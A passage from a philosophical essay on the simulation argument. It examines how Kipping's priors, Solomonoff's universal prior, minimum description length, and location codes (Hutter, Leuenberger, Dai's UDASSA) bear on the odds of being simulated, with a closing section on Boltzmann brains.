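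The one half comes entirely from the prior. Kipping averages over two hypotheses and keeps the number of simulations fixed in the second. Someone could instead treat each number of simulations as a separate hypothesis. With equal priors for every number from 0 to 12, the probability of the base level is about 0.24, and with equal priors for every number from 0 to 1,000, it is less than 0.01. If we keep Bostrom's three alternatives separate, give each a prior of 1/3, and assume twelve simulations under the third and none under the others, the probability is about 0.69. All these calculations give equal weight to the worlds within each hypothesis and differ only in how they partition the hypotheses, so equal priors over different partitions again give contradictory probabilities.

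Kipping also takes into account that our world has run no simulations. This is true of nine of the thirteen worlds in the hierarchy, and it is certain to be true if there are no simulations at all, so the odds move to 13 to 9 in favour of there being no simulations. The hierarchy's base level does run simulations, so the probability that we are in it is now 0, and the overall probability that we are at base level is 13/22, or about 0.59. But Kipping's hierarchy includes every simulation that will ever run, so this calculation again treats a world that hasn't run any simulations *yet* as one that never will.

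If we began running such simulations ourselves, we would refute the hypothesis that there are none, and the probability of the base level would drop from 0.54 to 1/4. Kipping finds that it would drop almost to zero in a deeper hierarchy. This is compatible with Thomas's warning about such discoveries. For someone who was already certain of the thirteen worlds, the same discovery would instead raise the probability of the base level from 1/13 to 1/4. The discovery's effect depends on how much credence the person had in a world without simulations.

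Under Kipping's prior, if someone learns that they are at the base level, Bayes' rule lowers their probability that there are any simulations from 1/2 to $1/(N+2)$. For a hypothesis with a million simulations, that is about one in a million. They would therefore have to be almost certain that their descendants will never run a million simulations, before considering anything about computers or what those descendants might want. Thomas's approach avoids this because it starts with an estimate of what unsimulated people are likely to do, but it then requires high credence in worlds full of simulations. The bland principle allows both approaches.

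Kipping himself says that a prior of one half may be too high for the hypothesis with simulations, because that hypothesis is a far more complex model than the one without them.

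## How a description-length prior assigns probability

Kipping's remark about complexity suggests another way to set priors, by giving less probability to hypotheses with longer descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, introduce the idea with two coffee mugs that are identical except for a word printed on one. The plain mug is simpler, because a full description of the other must also include the word.

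A description counts only if it picks out exactly one thing. "One thousand 9s in a row" completely describes a thousand-digit number. "A random thousand-digit number" is about as short, but it fits vastly many numbers, so it doesn't single out any of them. For most of those numbers, no description is much shorter than the digits themselves.

To measure length exactly, we can write descriptions as programs for a *universal computer*, a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

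$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is the universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and $U(p) = x$ means that $U$ prints $x$ and stops when it runs $p$. The result depends partly on which universal computer is used as the *reference machine*.

### Programs from coin tosses

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a prior. If we write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit and feed the bits to $U$, any particular program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a program ten bits longer than another is 1,024 times less probable.

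These probabilities have an infinite sum, because the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits have a total probability of 1 for each length $n$, and there are infinitely many lengths. The solution is to use *self-delimiting* programs, which mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a code of this kind, which puts the program's length in front of it. In a simple version, the five-bit program 10110 becomes 1110 101 10110. The machine counts three 1s before the first 0, so it reads the next three bits. These are 101, which is five in binary, so it reads five more bits and stops. A thousand-bit program needs only 21 extra bits.

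For self-delimiting programs, the total is never more than 1. This is the *Kraft inequality*:

$$\sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \leq 1$$

To see why it holds, suppose we keep tossing the coin forever. A fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of all infinite sequences of tosses begin with $p$. No sequence can begin with two different self-delimiting programs, since one of them would then be the beginning of the other. So adding up the fractions for all the programs counts no sequence twice, and the sum is at most 1.

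The *universal prior* of some data $x$ is the probability that $U$, fed with coin tosses, prints a string that begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that the output may continue after $x$. The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which the machine has printed all of $x$, so the Kraft inequality applies here too.

The data can be anything we can write as a string of bits. For a robot with a webcam, Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* uses every pixel of every frame, or about four gigabits per second. For the person at the desk, the string would record everything they have experienced. A program that outputs this string needs a description of the world and a *location code* that picks out that person's experiences.

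### A machine with four programs

A toy machine shows how this works. It has only four programs, so it isn't universal, but we can calculate all its probabilities. Programs B and D print the same output by different methods. B alternates between two symbols, while D checks whether each position in the output is odd or even.

| Program | Code | Output | Prior | After 01 | After 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
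| A | 0 | 000000… | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 010101… | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 110 | 010010… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| D | 111 | 010101… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before we see any data, the probability that the output begins with 01 is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. If we then observe 01, Bayes' rule eliminates A and doubles the probabilities of the others, so that they again add up to 1. All three remaining programs print 0 next, so seeing a 0 doesn't change their probabilities. For the fourth bit, B and D print 1 and C prints 0, so the probability of a 1 is 3/4. If a 1 appears, only B and D remain, with B twice as probable as D.

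Those odds will never change, because B and D predict the same value for every future bit. The same is true of the odds between a base-level world and a simulation that matches it perfectly.

### Choosing one description or keeping them all

Solomonoff's prior keeps every program that fits the data, whereas *minimum description length*, a method Jorma Rissanen developed for statistics, selects a single hypothesis. It describes the data in two parts, first a model and then the data encoded using that model, and picks the model that makes the total description shortest.

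The second part is short if the model makes the data probable, because a good code uses about $-\log_2 P$ bits for an outcome of probability $P$. Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Recording the exact sequence takes 1,000 bits with a model of a fair coin, but about 469 with a model of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Even if the second model takes 20 bits more to describe, the total is about 511 bits shorter. A model that listed every toss would need no second part, but the list would make the model long.

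If we give each model a prior of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its description, the model with the shortest total description also has the highest probability after the data. Minimum description length uses only that model to make predictions. In the toy example, it selects B after 010 and predicts that the next bit is 1 with certainty, whereas the mixture of programs gives a 1 probability 3/4.

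The difference could be much greater. Suppose one 20-bit program predicts a 1, and a thousand 24-bit programs predict a 0. Each of the longer programs has a sixteenth of the weight of the 20-bit program, but together they outweigh it by more than 62 to 1. Minimum description length would still select the 20-bit program.

Leonid Levin's *coding theorem* limits how often something like this can happen on a universal computer. For any finite string $x$,

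$$K(x) - c \;\leq\; -\log_2 \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)} \;\leq\; K(x)$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The second inequality is obvious, since the sum includes the shortest program. By the first, a string with many long programs must also have a short one. If the thousand 24-bit programs all print the same string, for example, then some program of about 14 bits plus $c$ prints it too. So minimum description length would go wrong here only if $c$ were more than about 6.

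To prove this, we run all the programs side by side and keep a running total for each string, adding a program's weight when it prints that string and stops. Each time a string's total passes another power of 1/2, say $2^{-n}$, we reserve a new codeword for it about $n$ bits long. The totals for all the strings sum to at most 1, so there is room for all the codewords. A fixed program that repeats this procedure can decode any of them, and its length is part of $c$.

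The two methods therefore nearly agree about finite strings if $c$ is small compared with the differences in length. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if $x$ is only the beginning of an output that may continue, the shortest program and the total weight needn't match even up to a constant. Lang thinks the theorem probably also fails for programs that compute the same function, such as two methods of sorting a list. The proof needs a procedure for recognising when another program belongs in the total, and no procedure can do this for functions in general. A hypothesis about the world that can be written in very many ways may therefore deserve more weight than its shortest version suggests.

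### Why regrouping causes no contradiction

The toy machine also shows how a description-length prior avoids partition inconsistency. The principle of indifference gives program A a probability of 1/4 if we list the four programs, 1/3 if we list the three different outputs, and 1/2 if we list only "all zeros" and "not all zeros". With description-length weights, A has a probability of 1/2 in every case. The three outputs get 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and merging the last two gives "not all zeros" the remaining 1/2. We assign weights once, to programs, and the probability of any cell is the sum of the weights in it, so it doesn't depend on how we partition the rest.

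The consistency comes from additivity, not from any preference for short programs. Giving each of the four programs 1/4 would be just as consistent, provided that nobody applied the rule again after regrouping them. But equal weights are impossible for an infinite list, and there are infinitely many programs for a universal computer. The description-length prior gives every one of them some weight and still keeps the total within 1. (The total can fall short of 1 because some sequences of tosses make the machine run forever without printing anything.)

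The words "simulated" and "base-level" are both short, but that is no reason to give these cells similar priors. Like "a random thousand-digit number", neither describes one particular thing. Rathmanner and Hutter call such a hypothesis *partial*, meaning that it stands for a set of complete hypotheses. To find the prior of "simulated", we would have to decide which programs belong under that heading and add up their weights.

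Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, also considers applying the rule twice, to detailed hypotheses and to coarser ones. A detailed hypothesis might give the proportions of black, white and coloured ravens, while a coarser one gives only the proportion of black ravens. We can weight the detailed hypotheses by description length and add up the results, or weight the coarser hypotheses directly. Hutter proves that the two answers agree up to a constant factor, as long as a short program converts the detailed hypotheses into the coarser ones.

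This is a weaker kind of consistency than it may seem. A constant factor hardly matters between hypotheses whose weights differ by a factor of $2^{1000}$, but a factor of a thousand could turn roughly even odds between two cells into about a thousand to one. Exact consistency therefore still requires assigning the weights only once.

### The indifference that remains

The fair coin gives 0 and 1 equal probability, so we still rely partly on the principle of indifference. On the toy machine, we could give each of the eight three-bit strings a probability of 1/8. Four of them begin with 0 and run program A, two begin with 10 and run B, and C and D get one each. This gives the same priors as the table. Hutter uses the same construction for a universal computer. A given program of $n$ bits begins $2^{l-n}$ of the strings of some large length $l$, which is a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the total.

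Equal probabilities for strings therefore lead to unequal probabilities for the hypotheses people name, much as a total of seven on two dice is more probable than a total of two, even though every pair of results is equally likely.

Where we apply indifference also determines whether we can learn anything. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. We learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and we want to predict what it does to 0. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit the observations, and each possible answer for 0 belongs to exactly $19^{15}$ of them. If all functions are equally probable, we therefore learn nothing about 0 from the observations. Carnap found the same problem with Keynes's equally probable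 sequences of balls. If we are indifferent between strings of program code instead, functions with short programs get more weight. On most familiar machines, that would favour the function that leaves every number unchanged.

The new prior can also learn something that Carnap's can't. With a uniform density over the proportion of black ravens, the probability that the next $k$ ravens are all black, after $n$ black ones, is

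$$\frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

With a uniform prior over the proportion of black ravens, after a thousand black ravens the probability that the next million are all black is only about 0.001, and for an endless series it is 0. A program that prints "black" forever is short, so the universal prior gives the endless series a positive probability, and enough black ravens make it almost certain. Hutter notes that sequences with an exception at an easily described position also have short programs, so this prior gives raven number $2^{20}$ a higher probability of not being black than most ravens near it.

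Sterkenburg describes a theorem by which a biased coin, or almost any other computable source of random bits, leads to the same family of universal priors as a fair coin. If one machine gives a prior with a biased coin, another machine gives the same prior with a fair coin. Indifference between bits is therefore one way of presenting these priors, but it can't justify them.

### Guarantees about prediction

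A better justification would be that the universal prior leads to good predictions. Suppose that one of the hypotheses in a mixture has weight $w$ and gives the data $x$ a probability of $\mu(x)$. The mixture's probability for $x$ is a sum of positive terms, one of which is $w\mu(x)$, so

$$M(x) \geq w\,\mu(x)$$

A standard way to score predictions is to add a loss of $-\log_2 P$ bits whenever an outcome occurs to which the predictor gave probability $P$. Over a whole sequence $x$, the total loss is $-\log_2 M(x)$ for the mixture and $-\log_2 \mu(x)$ for the single hypothesis. By the inequality above, the mixture's total exceeds the hypothesis's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$. This difference is the mixture's *regret*, and the bound holds for every sequence of any length.

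Suppose B is running in the toy example. Someone who knew this would lose nothing. The mixture loses 1 bit on the second place, where it gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, and about 0.42 bits on the fourth, where it gave 3/4. It loses nothing elsewhere, so its total regret is about 1.42 bits. Because B has a weight of 1/4, the regret could not have exceeded 2 bits.

If the data come from a computable source $\mu$, which may itself be random, there is also a limit on how far the mixture's predictions can stray from the true probabilities. Let $h_t$ be a measure of the distance between the two at step $t$, which is zero only if they are equal. Then the expected total satisfies

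$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E[h_t] \leq K(\mu)\ln 2$$

up to an additive constant. A sum over infinitely many steps can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 69. For complex sources it can be uselessly high. Hutter imagines seeing the same picture again and again, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The formula allows hundreds of thousands of errors, although anyone would expect the same picture after seeing it a few times. He gives a second limit that depends on how much there is left to learn, and after the first picture that is very little.

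Sterkenburg argues that these results don't directly support giving short programs more weight, because the proofs need only the inequality $M(x) \geq w\mu(x)$. Any prior that gives every hypothesis some positive weight satisfies it, whether or not it favors short programs. Hutter could reply that the size of $w$ matters too, and that no other reasonable computable set of weights gives a bound that is better by more than a constant. But that constant depends on the other set of weights, and it can be large enough to reverse a preference between two particular hypotheses.

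The guarantees give even less support to a ranking of worlds that look the same from inside. If we swapped the weights of B and D, every prediction on the toy machine would stay the same, and so would the total regret. Lang gives a similar example with three hypotheses: the data will be all 0s, the data will be all 1s, or a fair coin toss decided between the two. Giving each hypothesis a probability of 1/3 leads to the same predictions as giving 1/2 to each of the first two and nothing to the third. Predictive success therefore gives us no basis for dividing probability between hypotheses that differ only in what produces the data. Anyone who prefers a base-level world to a matching simulation because its program is shorter needs a further reason to think that shorter programs are more likely to be *true*.

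### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no method we can actually carry out could have guarantees this general. He was criticizing Carnap's attempt to find a formal system for learning from experience. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which starts with any predictor that a computer can run. We calculate the probability it assigns to the first bit being 1, then write down whichever bit has the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. We then give the predictor that bit as input and repeat these steps for the second bit, and so on.

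The resulting sequence is computable, because we have just described a program that produces it. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern. Every computable predictor fails in this way on some computable sequence. The universal prior succeeds on every computable sequence, so no computer can calculate its predictions.

The prior is nevertheless *semi-computable*, which means a computer can approach it from below. The computer runs all the programs side by side and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to its estimate of $M(x)$ whenever a program $p$ prints a string beginning with $x$. The estimate never falls, and it gets as close to $M(x)$ as we like. But we never know how close it is, because a program that hasn't printed anything yet may still print $x$ later.

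Sterkenburg explains this as the price of avoiding Putnam's argument. If we could list all the computable probability distributions with a computer, we could also compute a mixture of them, and the argument would refute it. Levin therefore used a wider class, which includes machines that may stop printing at some point and never continue. We *can* list these machines, and a mixture of them belongs to the same class. However, some probability now leaks away:

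$$M(x0) + M(x1) \leq M(x)$$

The difference is the probability that the machine prints $x$ and then nothing more. This probability has no clear meaning for a person who is certain to observe something next.

Levin's step works for the prior but not for its predictions. The predicted probability of a 1 after $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. As we run more programs, our estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg proves that no method can approach these predictions from below. If one could, we could compute a sequence by writing 1s until we found that the predicted probability of another 1 had risen above 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating this forever. This sequence would make the predictor fail infinitely often, although the predictor is supposed to learn every computable sequence.

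Hutter treats the universal prior as a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that anyone approximating it must decide when to stop calculating. If they follow a computable rule, they have a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

If we find a program that prints a string, we know that the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of that program, but no general method can determine whether a shorter one exists. The same is true of descriptions of worlds, so people who argue about whether a base-level world or a simulated one has the shorter description can compare only the shortest descriptions found so far.

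## The view that description length favours the base level

We can't be certain we have found the shortest description of a world, but we can ask what it would have to contain. A program that prints someone's experiences has to produce a world and then locate that person in it. If the person is simulated, the program has to locate a computer in an outer world and decode its electrical signals. The argument for the base level is that this takes extra bits, and each extra bit halves the weight of the simulation hypothesis.

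### Why a theory needs a location code

If theories were judged only by length, the best theory of everything would be useless. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows this with a short program that writes out the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, ...) as one endless string. Every finite string of bits appears in it, so if some finite string encodes the history of our universe, the program produces it, along with every other possible history. But nobody can predict anything from the output without knowing where in it they are. Specifying where our universe appears amounts to specifying its whole history, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

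Hutter therefore counts two programs. The program $q$ produces a world, and the program $s$ takes that world as input and prints what one observer in it observes. Among the pairs that reproduce all the observations so far, he selects the pair with the smallest total length:

$$\ell(q) + \ell(s)$$

He applies this to the move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred theory of the planets. Putting the Sun in the centre made $q$ simpler, but it made $s$ longer, because astronomers watch the planets from a moving Earth and $s$ has to convert the coordinates. If both theories fit the data equally well, the change is worthwhile only if $q$ shrinks by more than $s$ grows.

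Locating an observer within our own universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so we can pick out the Sun with 75 bits by numbering the stars in order of age. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more bits, and one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. By comparison, he guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that. However, the 111 bits only identify the person. The program $s$ must also extract what that person sees and hears from the behaviour of their particles, and Hutter doesn't estimate how many bits this would take.

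He also offers a reason to think shorter programs are more likely to be *true*, which successful prediction alone can't provide. He assumes that every computable universe exists, and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some enormous length. Each bit saved then doubles a program's share of the total, as in the construction that applies indifference to strings of program code. So we are most likely in a universe equivalent to the simplest one that fits our observations. In the four-program example, B would be twice as likely as D to be the program producing our world.

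This argument depends on the claim that all computable universes exist. Hutter points out that nobody could disprove the claim if our universe is computable, but that isn't evidence for it. He also simplifies the proof by considering only observers who see their entire universe, which makes $s$ unnecessary, but the disagreement over simulations is mostly about $s$.

### Simulated and biological minds in one universe

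*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) applies location codes to Bostrom's argument. If our descendants run simulations of their ancestors, their computers are part of the same universe as our brains. A program for the laws of physics produces both, so its length doesn't affect the comparison between simulated and unsimulated minds. The program that finds a mind in the history of the universe and reads it out can differ in length, which may depend on the mind's *substrate*, the kind of physical device it runs on, such as a brain or an electronic processor.

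Let $f_S$ be the average probability that a random program, given the complete history of the universe, prints the state of a particular simulated mind, and let $f_R$ be the same average for real, biological minds. If there are $|S|$ simulated minds and $|R|$ real ones, the odds that someone is simulated are

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})} \approx \frac{|S|}{|R|} \times \frac{f_S}{f_R}$$

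Bostrom's calculation corresponds to the case where $f_S = f_R$. If a simulated mind takes $\delta$ more bits to find and read than a real one, $f_S/f_R$ is about $2^{-\delta}$. Suppose there are a million simulated minds for each real one. With no extra bits, the odds are a million to one that you are simulated. Twenty extra bits reduce the odds by a factor of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, which makes them almost even. With 40 extra bits, the odds are about one to a million.

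The formula doesn't require exact duplicates. Leuenberger argues that no civilisation could have the resources to simulate every physical event in its past, so most simulated minds would differ in some details from any mind that really existed. A complete record of a mind would then contain enough information, in principle, to show whether that mind was simulated. But nobody can inspect their own mind that closely or do the necessary calculation, so people have to rely on the prior.

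Leuenberger concludes that Bostrom's argument is a "false trilemma", because a difference of more than a few bits in code length would allow a fourth possibility, in which there are vast numbers of simulated people but we can be almost certain that we are not among them. This is right if Bostrom's third alternative is that *we* are almost certainly simulated. If it is that almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, the three alternatives remain exhaustive, since code lengths don't change how many people there are. Leuenberger's argument is really against the bland principle of indifference.

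### The room with two doors

The formula alone doesn't favour the base level, because $\delta$ could be negative. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, uses a thought experiment to argue that $\delta$ is positive for an ordinary computer.

Suppose a scientist scans the brain of a philosopher who badly needs money, then uses a supercomputer to simulate the philosopher's brain cells, body and surroundings. The philosopher and the copy talk by video until both admit they don't know which of them is the original. Each is in a room with a red door and a blue door. If the original leaves through the red door, he gets a large reward, but if the copy does, it dies under torture. If they leave through the blue door, the original gets nothing and the copy ends painlessly. The reward isn't worth being tortured for, so at even odds the philosopher should choose blue. If the odds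 are a million to one that he is the original, Leuenberger thinks he should choose red.

To estimate the odds, Leuenberger divides the shortest program for the philosopher's experience into four parts. The first computes the history of the universe, the second finds his mind in it, the third turns the physical events there into a description of what his neurons are doing, and the fourth turns that description into the structure of his experience. The first and last parts are the same, or nearly the same, for the original and the copy. Leuenberger expects the biggest difference in the third. In a brain, a description of how electric charges move may already be close to a description of the neurons. In a supercomputer, the movements of charges represent binary numbers, and the program must also decode how layers of software use those numbers to represent the shapes and activity of simulated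 cells.

If this took only 20 extra bits, the odds would be about a million to one in favour of the original. Since software is usually far more complex than that, Leuenberger thinks the real odds are much higher, and his philosopher walks through the red door.

But the copy has the same memories and follows the same argument, so it walks through the red door too. However often the scientist repeats the experiment, half of the people who take Leuenberger's advice are tortured. Bostrom's principle lets almost everyone win a bet on whether they are simulated, while Leuenberger's formula leads almost everyone to lose it if there are a million simulated minds for each real one and each simulated mind takes 40 extra bits to describe.

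Leuenberger has a possible answer, because he interprets the prior as the *quantity* of consciousness in a mind. A copy that takes 20 more bits to read then has only about a millionth as much experience, so its torture matters far less. But the argument from description length doesn't establish this substantial claim about minds. The length of the program measures how hard it is to identify a mind from a complete physical record. It isn't clear why that should affect how much the copy suffers, when its simulated neurons do everything that the original's neurons do.

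### The thirteen worlds again

The known hierarchy of thirteen worlds shows how such costs add up when simulations contain further simulations. Suppose that moving from a world to one of its simulations costs $d$ bits, and that all thirteen worlds are otherwise alike. Each of the three worlds at depth 1 then has a weight of $2^{-d}$ relative to the base level, and each of the nine at depth 2 has $2^{-2d}$. The probability of the base level is

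$$P(\text{base}) = \frac{1}{1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-d} + 9 \cdot 2^{-2d}}$$

| Extra bits per descent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |

At 0 bits, each world counts equally and the base level has a probability of 1/13. At 2 bits, the base level is the most probable level, and at 10 bits it is almost certain.

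A cost of 0 bits is not possible if a program has to say which simulation it enters. Suppose that whenever the program reaches a world, it reads a codeword that either means "stop here", because the observer lives in this world, or names one of the world's simulations. In a simulation, it reads another codeword from the same code. Let "stop here" take $b$ bits, and let the names of the simulations take $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$ bits. The codewords are self-delimiting, so the Kraft inequality requires

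$$2^{-b} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} 2^{-\ell_i} \leq 1$$

The sum over the simulations is therefore less than 1. The total weight of the observers at each depth is at most this sum times the total weight of those one level up, so no level can outweigh the level above it. For three simulations, we could use 00 for "stop here" and 01, 10 and 11 for the simulations, which is the case $d = 2$ in the table.

Running more simulations doesn't give the deeper levels more weight, because their names get longer. If each world ran a million simulations, each name would need about 20 bits, and the million together would still have less weight than the world that runs them. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard found a similar decline from one level to the next by counting computing power, but here it follows from the code alone. The code also determines how steep the decline is. If "stop here" takes 1 bit, the base level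 gets at least half of the total weight, however deep the hierarchy goes. If it takes 10 bits, three levels could have almost equal weight, and the base level would get only slightly more than 1/3.

The proof requires programs to use the same code at every level, and the shortest programs may not do so. People in a simulation might be easier to locate than people at the base level, for example because the simulators keep a list of them. A program could also point directly to a place in the base-level world, which might contain either a brain or a computer, instead of descending through the levels.

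### How location codes count copies

Hutter mentions that we can pick out an observer by putting all the candidates in order and giving an index, as he does with stars and people, or by giving coordinates in space and time. Both methods take relatively few bits for a single observer, but they can lead to very different odds for a large population of simulated people.

Suppose every place in the history of the universe has an address of the same length. Each simulated person then adds the weight of their own address, so a million people have a million times the weight of one. If we instead identify each person by naming a class, such as "simulated people", and then giving an index within it, the index for a million people takes about 20 bits. This reduces each person's weight by a factor of about a million, so the class as a whole has the same weight whether it contains a million people or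 one.

The following odds hold if there are a million simulated people for each real one and the two classes are equally easy to name.

| Extra bits to read a simulated mind | Odds of being simulated, using addresses | Odds of being simulated, using a class and an index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 to 1 | about 1 to a million |
| 40 | about 1 to a million | about 1 to a trillion |

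This complicates Leuenberger's formula, which multiplies the number of simulated minds by a substrate factor as though that factor depended only on the hardware. If the shortest programs identify a mind by a class and an index, the factor falls as the number of minds rises, and the two effects cancel. Leuenberger mentions in his later essay that selecting one mind takes more bits as the number of minds grows, but he expects this to matter much less than the bits needed to read software. Yet selecting one mind from a million takes 20 bits, the same number he uses to get odds of a million to one.

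A program could also specify the class "people", simulated or not, and give an index in the combined list. Everyone would then have the same weight, and the odds would return to a million to one before we allow for any difference in reading. So the choice between partitions reappears inside the location code. It doesn't lead to a contradiction there, because each program still gets only one weight, but to know the odds we would have to know which of these programs are shortest.

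Wei Dai proposed a rule that avoids choosing a class. It is part of UDASSA, an approach that gives weight to individual moments of experience and that Dai first put forward on an internet mailing list. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". As *Problems with the Universal Distribution* describes the rule, a universe contributes to each moment its own weight multiplied by the fraction of its resources involved in the experience. Hutter's list of whole numbers then causes no trouble, because the digits that encode any one experience are a vanishingly small fraction of the list. A drawback is that the rule penalises large universes. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* gives the example of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which describes a universe vastly bigger than the classical one.

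When applied to simulations, Dai's rule makes the number of people much less important. If we measure resources by mass, the $10^{25}$ people whom Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard would fit into a computer with the mass of one brain would together have about as much probability weight as a single biological person. But the rule doesn't always favour the base level. A computer with the mass of the Earth would have more than a hundred trillion times the mass of all living human brains, so a civilisation that built one to run simulations could make it very probable that a given person is simulated.

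Location codes can also treat exact duplicates unequally. Suppose a million identical people are in rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000, and we write each room number in a self-delimiting code that puts the number's length in front of it. Room 1 then takes 4 bits and room 734,288 takes 31, so the person in room 1 has about 134 million times the weight of the person in room 734,288. If we divide each weight by the total, each of the million people should be about 53% confident of being in room 1, although only one of them is there.

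We could treat everyone equally by writing every room number with 20 bits. But the universal prior includes this code and many others, so rooms with especially short descriptions keep some advantage. With infinitely many rooms, we can't weight everyone equally, but we can still get an answer from unequal weights. That helps anyone who thinks the universe might be infinite, but it doesn't explain why the person in room 1 should count for more when there are only two rooms.

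Dai later gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he considers someone who has to guess "yes" or "no" to win financial support for their survivors. Counting copies of the person favours "yes", but "no" supports the survivors in nine times as many universes. Dai would answer "no", since the number of copies in each universe has no effect on the outcome he cares about. The same reasoning applies to the room with two doors. The original and the copy will choose alike, so the philosopher is in effect choosing for both. If he cares equally about what happens to each of them, he should take the blue door however probable it is that he is the original, because the reward isn't worth the torture.

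### Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists have a similar problem with observers who arise by accident. In some models of the universe, random fluctuations in a nearly uniform gas of particles occasionally produce a *Boltzmann brain*, which briefly has experiences, including false memories of an orderly past, and then dissolves. If such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, counting observers equally implies that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. This would undermine the evidence for the model, so many cosmologists reject any model that predicts too many such brains.

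Ebtekar and colleagues disagree, citing work by Hutter and by Markus Müller to argue that observers with a universal prior will regard themselves as ordinary even if they know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains. If so, the number of such brains is no reason to reject a model. Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that someone with a uniform prior over all possible observations has the problem even in a universe with no Boltzmann brains, because that person should expect any order they have seen to dissolve at once.

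They calculate no code lengths, but Hutter's list of whole numbers suggests why the argument works. Suppose an experience contains $n$ bits of detail. Chance produces that pattern in only about one in $2^n$ places, so saying where it occurs generally takes about $n$ bits, as many as describing the experience directly. Even if the universe contains infinitely many such brains, the weights of all places add up to at most 1, and places with the right pattern have only about $2^{-n}$ of that total. Leuenberger puts the brain's memory capacity in the petabyte range, and a petabyte is $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits. By Hutter's estimates, we can describe the laws of physics with at most 160,000 bits and point to an ordinary person with 111 more. Unless extracting the experience from the person's brain takes an enormous number of extra bits, the ordinary observer has far more weight.

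This argument would fail if every place had an address of the same length, because Boltzmann brains would then get most of the probability simply by being so numerous, as simulated minds can. The argument requires shorter codes for places that are easy to describe, such as those early in the history of the universe, so it relies on the same kind of inequality that favoured the person in room 1.

The argument against Boltzmann brains is also much stronger than the one against simulations. A program has to describe a Boltzmann brain bit by bit because the brain arises by accident, whereas a simulated mind follows from the laws of physics, which produce the simulators who build the computer that runs it. The program needs extra bits only to find the mind in the computer and interpret it, and nothing so far shows that this takes anywhere near a petabyte.

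### Reading brains and reading computers

According to Leuenberger, the AI researcher Özkural claimed that the simulation hypothesis has a probability of $2^{-99000}$, which is a decimal point followed by nearly 30,000 zeros. He based this on the complexity of the initial state of the agent who created the simulation.

Leuenberger dismisses the approach as "completely incorrect". He doesn't explain why in that passage, but his formula suggests a reason. If the simulators evolved in a universe with simple laws, the program for those laws already produces them, so we only have to specify where they are. Hutter's estimates suggest that locating a particular person takes about a hundred bits. Özkural's figure would make more sense for a creator whose complexity had no simpler explanation, such as a designer who existed from the beginning.

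Leuenberger's own claim that a mind in software takes more bits to read out has a similar weakness. He infers the extra bits from the complexity of the simulator's software. But that software exists in the universe too, so a program that reads out the copy's mind can use it. In his thought experiment, the supercomputer already turns its internal numbers into a face and a voice for the video call. It might also be able to save the activity of every simulated neuron to a file, labelled and in order. Finding and reading that file could take far fewer bits than reconstructing the same information from the particles in a living brain, where nothing is labelled and the program has to work out what counts as a neuron. Simulators could even design the file so that short programs can find it.

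The comparison also depends on what counts as an experience. Hutter suggests using the signals that reach the brain from the senses. A simulator has to calculate these signals anyway, so they may already exist as a simple list of numbers. Leuenberger instead uses the state of the whole brain, because damage to the visual cortex can change what someone experiences while the signals from their eyes stay the same. Using the whole brain makes the reading program more complicated for both kinds of mind, and it isn't obvious which kind has the larger increase.

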